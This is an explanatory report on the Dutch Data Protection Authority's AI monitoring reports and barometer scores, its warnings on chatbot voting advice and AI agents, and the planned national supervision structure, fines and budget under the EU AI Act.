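In the fourth edition, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025), the AP gave its lowest score to progress on technical standards and to learning from incidents. In the fifth, from the summer of 2025, algorithm registration also dropped to the lowest score.

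The sixth edition, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), is dated February 2026. The AP published it on 5 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority's inquiry into risks and discriminatory use of artificial intelligence* (2026). By then the AP had dropped "risks" from the title, and it now reports on opportunities too. The main theme is recruitment, where both employers and applicants are using much more AI. The AP wants makers of recruitment systems to be able to show that their systems help pick the most suitable candidate and do not discriminate, and to explain the result to the candidate.

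Employers use online game-based tests to make a first selection of candidates, but outsiders cannot tell how some of these tests predict job performance. With one test, the employer receives more detailed results than the candidate does. A rejected candidate can hardly challenge an assessment without knowing what the employer saw. The AP also pointed out that a procedure can be unfair even if the system used at each step is fair, so employers have to examine the whole process.

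MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) mentions another finding, that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms. The AI Act applies only to AI systems, so an organisation that mislabels its systems may overlook its obligations under it.

### The AI impact barometer

In the RAN, the AP also scores how well the Netherlands controls algorithms and AI. Waag's *Rapportage AI en Algoritmes Nederland (RAN)* calls these scores the AI impact barometer, a somewhat misleading name, since the scores in the sixth edition measure control, not impact. The AP scores nine "pillars", such as supervision and registration, on four levels: on course (green), needs attention (light pink), needs increased attention (purple) and insufficient progress (dark purple). It explains each score in a sentence or two.

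Visser (2026), in *AI-Impactbarometer op rood*, announced that the barometer had turned red. The lowest level in the AP's own table is dark purple, which applied to four of the nine pillars in the winter of 2025/26, compared with two the previous summer. Five of the pillars can be followed back to February 2025:

| Pillar | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and powers for supervising AI | On course | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
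| Usable technical standards | Insufficient progress | Needs increased attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Needs increased attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Learning from incidents | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance and auditing | Needs increased attention | Needs increased attention | Needs increased attention |

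The score for supervision fell the most, from the best to the worst in a year. The Netherlands had missed the AI Act's deadlines for organising supervision, and the European Commission had proposed postponing parts of the act. The AP has an interest in this score because it was waiting for new tasks and funding, but anyone can verify that the deadlines had passed.

The rating for standards improved briefly and then fell back. Of the roughly ten European standards that companies need in order to comply with the AI Act, only the one on quality management was far enough along for a public consultation in autumn 2026. The rating for the development of a national AI sector, however, rose to "on course", helped by new investment and plans for a Dutch AI factory.

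The scores are less precise than they look in the table. The AP says that AI places higher demands on society every year, so a pillar's score can drop even if nothing has got worse. The barometer is most useful where the explanation for a score refers to something countable, as it does for registration.

### What the reports have led to

Registration is the best test of the RAN's influence, because the AP has asked for it since the first edition. In December 2023 the national register contained more than 235 algorithms. The government wanted to consider, alongside the AI Act, a legal duty to register, but more than two years later there was still no general duty.

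The AP compared the register with a list of 370 algorithms that ministries had drawn up for the AI Act. In July 2025 the register contained only 199 algorithms from ministries and their agencies, rising to 232 by late 2025. Many municipalities had not registered any algorithms. Of the algorithms that public bodies added or updated between June and December 2025, almost 20 per cent were for secure email or for removing names from documents. Only 15 per cent concerned core municipal tasks in care and social services, where an algorithm is much more likely to affect someone's life.

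There has been some progress. The police have registered CAS, the system the AP criticised in the first edition, and the child protection board has added a system that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend. The AP's criticism may have contributed, but so may pressure from Parliament and the ministries' own campaign to fill the register.

The government has responded slowly. The AP published the fourth edition on 12 February 2025, a parliamentary committee asked for a response in April, and the state secretary replied on 21 August in the Interior Ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The cabinet, by then a caretaker government, thanked the AP for its insights. Because a new edition appears every half year, a reply this late can do little to shape the next one.

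The RAN has been more useful to Parliament, which can use it to question ministers, than in changing what organisations do. The best-known case of a minister stopping an algorithm in these years began with journalists rather than the RAN. In June 2023 the education minister halted a fraud detection algorithm at DUO, the agency that pays student grants, after journalists had investigated possible discrimination. The AP then took action under the GDPR. The DCA was only six months old at the time, so the case is not a fair test of its ability to spot risks. But the case does show that a problem becomes hard to ignore once someone can identify a specific system and its victims, which a broad report on trends seldom does.

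### Warnings outside the regular reports

The AP has also issued separate warnings about specific uses of AI. The most thoroughly tested warning came before the October 2025 parliamentary election and concerned chatbots as voting aids. The AP used statements from two well-known Dutch voting aids to build profiles matching the positions of political parties. It then asked four chatbots to name the three most suitable parties for each profile, and checked whether the advice fitted the party the profile was based on.

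The chatbots mostly sent left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and right-wing conservative profiles to the PVV, whatever party the profile was based on. They rarely recommended parties in the centre. The AP called this a "vacuum cleaner effect". It told voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to take effective measures, since their existing safeguards often failed.

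The test suited its purpose well because each profile had a known correct answer. However, real voters are less consistent than profiles built from a party's positions, and the test did not show how many people followed the advice. According to figures the AP cited, 11 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 used chatbots for news, compared with 5 per cent of the whole population.

In early 2026 the AP warned about the security risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and named the fast-growing OpenClaw as an example. An agent that makes appointments needs access to a calendar, and one that pays bills needs access to money, so a mistake or a break-in can do more harm than a wrong answer from a chatbot. The AP advised organisations to limit an agent to one specific task. The government referred to the warning in its answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer (2026) and added that it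 can become unclear who is responsible for what an agent does.

In October 2026 the AP turned its attention to debt collectors, which increasingly use algorithms and AI (Nieuws.nl, *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*, 2026). Debtors cannot choose who collects their debts, much as parents could not avoid the Benefits office. Here the AP can do more than warn, because debt collectors process personal data and so must comply with the GDPR.

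## The AP's proposed role under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. Unlike the GDPR, it also covers AI systems that use no personal data. On 20 April 2026 the Dutch cabinet proposed that the AP supervise compliance with most of the Act. The cabinet also published a draft of the Implementation Act, the bill that would name the Dutch supervisors and give them their powers. The AP cannot enforce the AI Act until that bill becomes law.

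### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act sets stricter rules for AI that poses greater risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It bans some practices, such as using AI to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet.

High-risk AI systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet requirements, for example on data and risk management. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as certain machines and medical devices. Others are high-risk because of their use. The act lists about 30 such uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration. Except in biometrics, the makers of systems for these uses may assess their own compliance, so a supervisor's check may be the first independent one.

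Transparency duties apply to systems at any level of risk. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, that a system is reading their emotions, or that a video is a deepfake.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. National supervisors usually supervise the applications that other companies build on these models. If a national supervisor suspects that the model itself breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to investigate.

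### The advice behind the proposal

Each EU country has to appoint at least one market surveillance authority to check and enforce compliance with the act. The Dutch government asked the AP and the RDI, the national digital infrastructure inspectorate, how to organise this supervision. After consulting the other supervisors, they sent three letters of advice, ending with the *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024) of 7 November 2024. They wanted the supervisors to deal with the act's complexity among themselves instead of passing it on to companies.

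Choosing supervisors for products was easy because five inspectorates already supervise them. For the eight areas of high-risk use, the government could appoint the closest existing supervisor in each area or a single supervisor for most of them. The AP and the RDI preferred a single supervisor for most areas and wanted it to be the AP. The AI Act covers everyone from the maker of a system to its user, but the Education Inspectorate, for example, supervises schools and not the companies that sell them software.

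The advice gives an example of this difficulty. In it, nearly all secondary schools use the same AI system to assess pupils, and the system may discriminate. The market surveillance authority could order the maker to recall and repair it, and restrict its use in the meantime. Schools would suddenly have to assess pupils without it, so the authority would need to work out the timing with the Education Inspectorate, relying on the Inspectorate's knowledge of schools.

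The AP and the RDI also recommended that the AP supervise compliance with the transparency duties. Many chatbots and image generators are not high-risk, so dividing supervision by high-risk area would have left them without an obvious supervisor.

The cabinet adopted most of the advice, as the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) told Parliament in a letter on 20 April. Aleid Wolfsen, then chair of the AP, said he was pleased that the cabinet had followed the advice almost completely, according to Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*. His approval is weak evidence of the plan's quality, since the AP had helped to design it.

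### Ten supervisors

The cabinet wants to appoint ten market surveillance authorities. The law firm Loyens & Loeff counts eight, apparently because it leaves out the two for the courts.

| Authority | Proposed area |
|---|---|
| AP | Nearly all prohibited practices, most transparency duties and most high-risk uses |
| RDI | Critical infrastructure (with the ILT) and radio equipment |
| ILT (environment and transport inspectorate) | Critical infrastructure (with the RDI), pleasure boats and cableways |
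| AFM (financial markets authority) | Financial institutions, including manipulative AI |
| DNB (central bank) | Financial institutions |
| NVWA (food and consumer product authority) | Consumer products such as toys |
| NLA (labour inspectorate) | Lifts, pressure equipment and professional machinery |
| IGJ (health inspectorate) | Medical devices |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI systems of most courts |
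| Chair of the Council of State's judicial division | AI systems of that division |

The RDI would be the national contact point for questions about the act and would coordinate the supervisors together with the AP. The bill formally assigns these tasks to the minister of economic affairs, because the RDI is part of the ministry.

Under the proposed division, the AP would supervise companies that sell software for ranking job applicants and employers that use it, including banks. The AFM and DNB would supervise banks' credit models, because lending is a financial service. The AP would supervise creditworthiness assessments by companies outside the financial sector. It also continues to supervise whether banks' credit models comply with the GDPR.

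If a bank used AI to manipulate customers into taking out expensive loans, the AFM would act, since it already enforces rules against misleading consumers of financial products. The AP would act if a web shop used AI to manipulate its customers. The bill is less clear about this division than the cabinet's letter. It names the AP, the AFM and DNB for all prohibited practices and leaves their exact roles to a later ministerial regulation. It also does not name DNB for the transparency duties, although the letter does.

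The health inspectorate would supervise a medical device that uses AI to analyse scans. Software that decides which emergency patients need help first is on the AP's list, but it may also count as a medical device, in which case both supervisors could be responsible.

Courts are a special case because the AI Act must not undermine their independence. The procurator general would supervise the AI systems of most courts and of the procurator general's own office. The chair of the Council of State's judicial division would likewise supervise the division's own systems. Neither could impose a fine, because the bill's chapter on enforcement does not apply to them. Someone who believes that a court has broken the AI Act could ask the procurator general to bring the matter before the Supreme Court, which would rule on whether it had. The complaint could not be about the content of a judgment. These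 rules protect judges from outside interference, but they give people much weaker protection against a court than they would have against a municipality.

### A separate board member

The cabinet wants the AP's supervision of the AI Act to be independent of its supervision of the GDPR and equal in rank. The draft bill, officially the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, therefore requires the AP to put one board member other than the chair in charge of the AI Act. The board can take a decision under the act only if this member votes for it. The AP must also separate the staff who work on the AI Act from its other staff, except for support services.

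This should help to prevent the AP from treating the AI Act as another privacy law. Faulty AI can injure someone without misusing personal data, and the act is also meant to encourage innovation. But the voting rule lets one member block a fine that the rest of the board wants. That member cannot impose a fine without the others' support, so the rule makes inaction more likely when the board disagrees.

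The separation could also divide a single case between two parts of the AP. A self-learning model for selecting benefit applications, like the one in the childcare benefits scandal, might break both laws. One part would then examine whether the model was allowed to use applicants' nationality, and the other whether its makers had tested it properly. The two would have to share evidence and agree on what to demand, or the organisation under investigation could receive conflicting orders from the same authority.

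The bill would also let the minister of economic affairs set policy rules for how the AP cooperates with other supervisors and supports innovation, but not for how it investigates and punishes breaches. The minister could not set any such rules for the AP's supervision of high-risk AI in policing, migration and elections, where the AI Act requires extra independence.

### Powers and fines

Under the bill, the AP could order an organisation to correct an AI system, restrict or ban its use, or have it withdrawn from the market. Its inspectors could use a false identity to obtain a system or gain access to it if they wrote a report explaining why this was necessary. They could enter a home without the resident's consent if an examining magistrate authorised it. If a system posed a serious risk and nothing else worked, the AP could, with a magistrate's permission, order someone to remove online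 content or display a warning. It could not order a general block on internet traffic.

Investigating under a false identity is most useful for products that anyone can buy or try, such as a chatbot presented as human. It would hardly help with a model that a ministry uses only internally. If such a model is high-risk, the AI Act requires its maker to give supervisors access to its documentation and training data.

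The bill takes its maximum fines from Article 99 of the AI Act:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties for high-risk systems, and transparency duties | €15 million or 3 per cent |
| Giving a supervisor incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1 per cent |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. Under the AI Act, the AP could impose a separate fine for a false answer to a request for information. This power would have been useful against the Tax Administration, whose false statements in the childcare benefits case could only count as an aggravating circumstance.

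The AI Act lets each country decide how far supervisors may fine public bodies. The Dutch bill contains no exemption for them, so the AP could fine a ministry or a municipality, though the fine would probably have as little financial effect as in 2021.

The government aims for "pure and low-burden" implementation, as Conventus Law reports, and has added no national requirements. However, the bill attaches fines to some duties that Article 99 does not list. One is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the AP has told organisations to prepare for. It mainly applies to public bodies and organisations that provide public services. Another is the duty to explain a decision to someone a high-risk system has seriously affected. A fine for refusing an explanation could help people who, like many parents in the benefits scandal, never learned why an organisation had singled them out.

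The supervisors would also have to set up a joint "sandbox", in which makers of AI could get legal and technical advice while they develop a system. It would not provide computing power or data, and participants would still have to obey the law. If a participant wanted to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, the AP would advise on whether this was allowed.

### Objections to spreading the work

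Five parties questioned the plan in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The liberal VVD thought the cabinet had described its choice of ten supervisors without justifying it, and worried about efficiency. The Christian Democratic CDA asked how companies and citizens would know where to go. D66 asked whether the AP and the RDI could draw up joint guidelines. The right-wing JA21 asked who would take the lead when two supervisors were responsible for the same system.

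The cabinet argues mainly that organisations can keep dealing with supervisors they already know. A lift manufacturer would not have to deal with a second inspectorate because its lifts contain AI. The AP would take the areas that have no obvious supervisor, which limits fragmentation. The bill also requires the supervisors to publish a protocol on how they will work together and interpret the act's terms as consistently as possible.

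The system is less fragmented than its ten supervisors make it look. Seven of them are there because the AI Act assigns products and financial institutions to their existing supervisors unless a country has a good reason to choose others. A single AI supervisor would still overlap with other supervisors, because the health inspectorate would continue to enforce the law on medical devices and DNB would continue to supervise banks. The AP gets most of the areas in which the Netherlands had a real choice.

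JA21's question is harder to answer. The AP and the RDI would coordinate, but the bill does not let them overrule another supervisor, so the main weakness of the DCA's coordinating role would remain. In 2024 the AP and the RDI expected disagreements about specific cases and suggested that supervisors agree in advance on how to handle them. That could work when both sides want a solution, but the bill contains no general rule for deciding which supervisor prevails when they do not.

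### What the AP can enforce in the meantime

The cabinet accepted from the start that the Implementation Act would probably be late. In April 2026 it opened a six-week public consultation and asked the proposed supervisors whether they could carry out their new tasks. The AFM responded on 11 June with its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026). A note by the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering scheduled the revised bill for the Council of Ministers around the summer. The Council of State would then advise on it before it went to Parliament. Both houses have to approve the bill, so even on this schedule it was unlikely to take effect in 2026.

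The obligations do not depend on the bill, because the AI Act applies directly in every EU country. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Commission began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, when new transparency requirements also took effect. The duties for high-risk uses were due to take effect on the same day, but the set of amendments known as the AI omnibus, *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (Europees Parlement en Raad, 2026), changed the timetable. Monterie gives December 2027 as the new date for the test before high-risk use. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Commission had proposed August 2028 at the latest.

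The postponement gives the Netherlands time to have supervisors ready for high-risk AI. It does not help with the prohibitions, which by December 2026 had applied for 22 months without a Dutch supervisor that could enforce them under the AI Act. The AP also cannot fine a company whose chatbot pretends to be human solely for breaking the new transparency rules.

For now the AP has to rely on the GDPR, which covers some of the same practices as the AI Act because manipulative AI often uses personal data and facial images are personal data. In 2024 the AP fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR for building a facial recognition database from photos on the internet. Other supervisors can also use their own laws. The consumer authority ACM, for example, can already intervene when a company uses an algorithm to mislead consumers. A manipulative system can still fall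 outside the powers of all these supervisors if it uses no personal data and does not break consumer law or another existing law.

The delay also means that the AP will probably never be able to fine organisations for breaches of the AI Act that ended before it received the power to do so. It faced the same problem with the Benefits office's searches before 2016.

### New tasks and a smaller budget

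Monterie reports that a €3.1 million cut will leave the AP with €56.8 million in 2027, a reduction of about 5 per cent. The AP may have to prepare that year for its largest new task since the GDPR. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the Ministry of Economic Affairs gave the RDI and the DCA an unrelated €3.1 million between them in 2024 to prepare for the AI Act.

Despite the cut, the government may still add money for the new work when the bill passes. But in its April letter the cabinet also mentioned the possibility of shifting priorities within existing budgets. The left-wing party PRO thought it unrealistic to expect supervision of the AI Act without higher costs, and asked the cabinet to promise that the AP's other tasks would not suffer. JA21 pointed out that AI specialists are scarce, so the AP may struggle to hire them even if it has the money.

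The bill would let supervisors charge companies for some of the costs of supervising them, at rates the minister sets. This could help, but the AP would have to pay staff and build up expertise before it could charge anyone. The AP and the RDI warned in 2024 that their plan would work only with enough people and money. Funding could also delay the bill, because the cabinet will not send it to Parliament until it has found the money to cover the costs.
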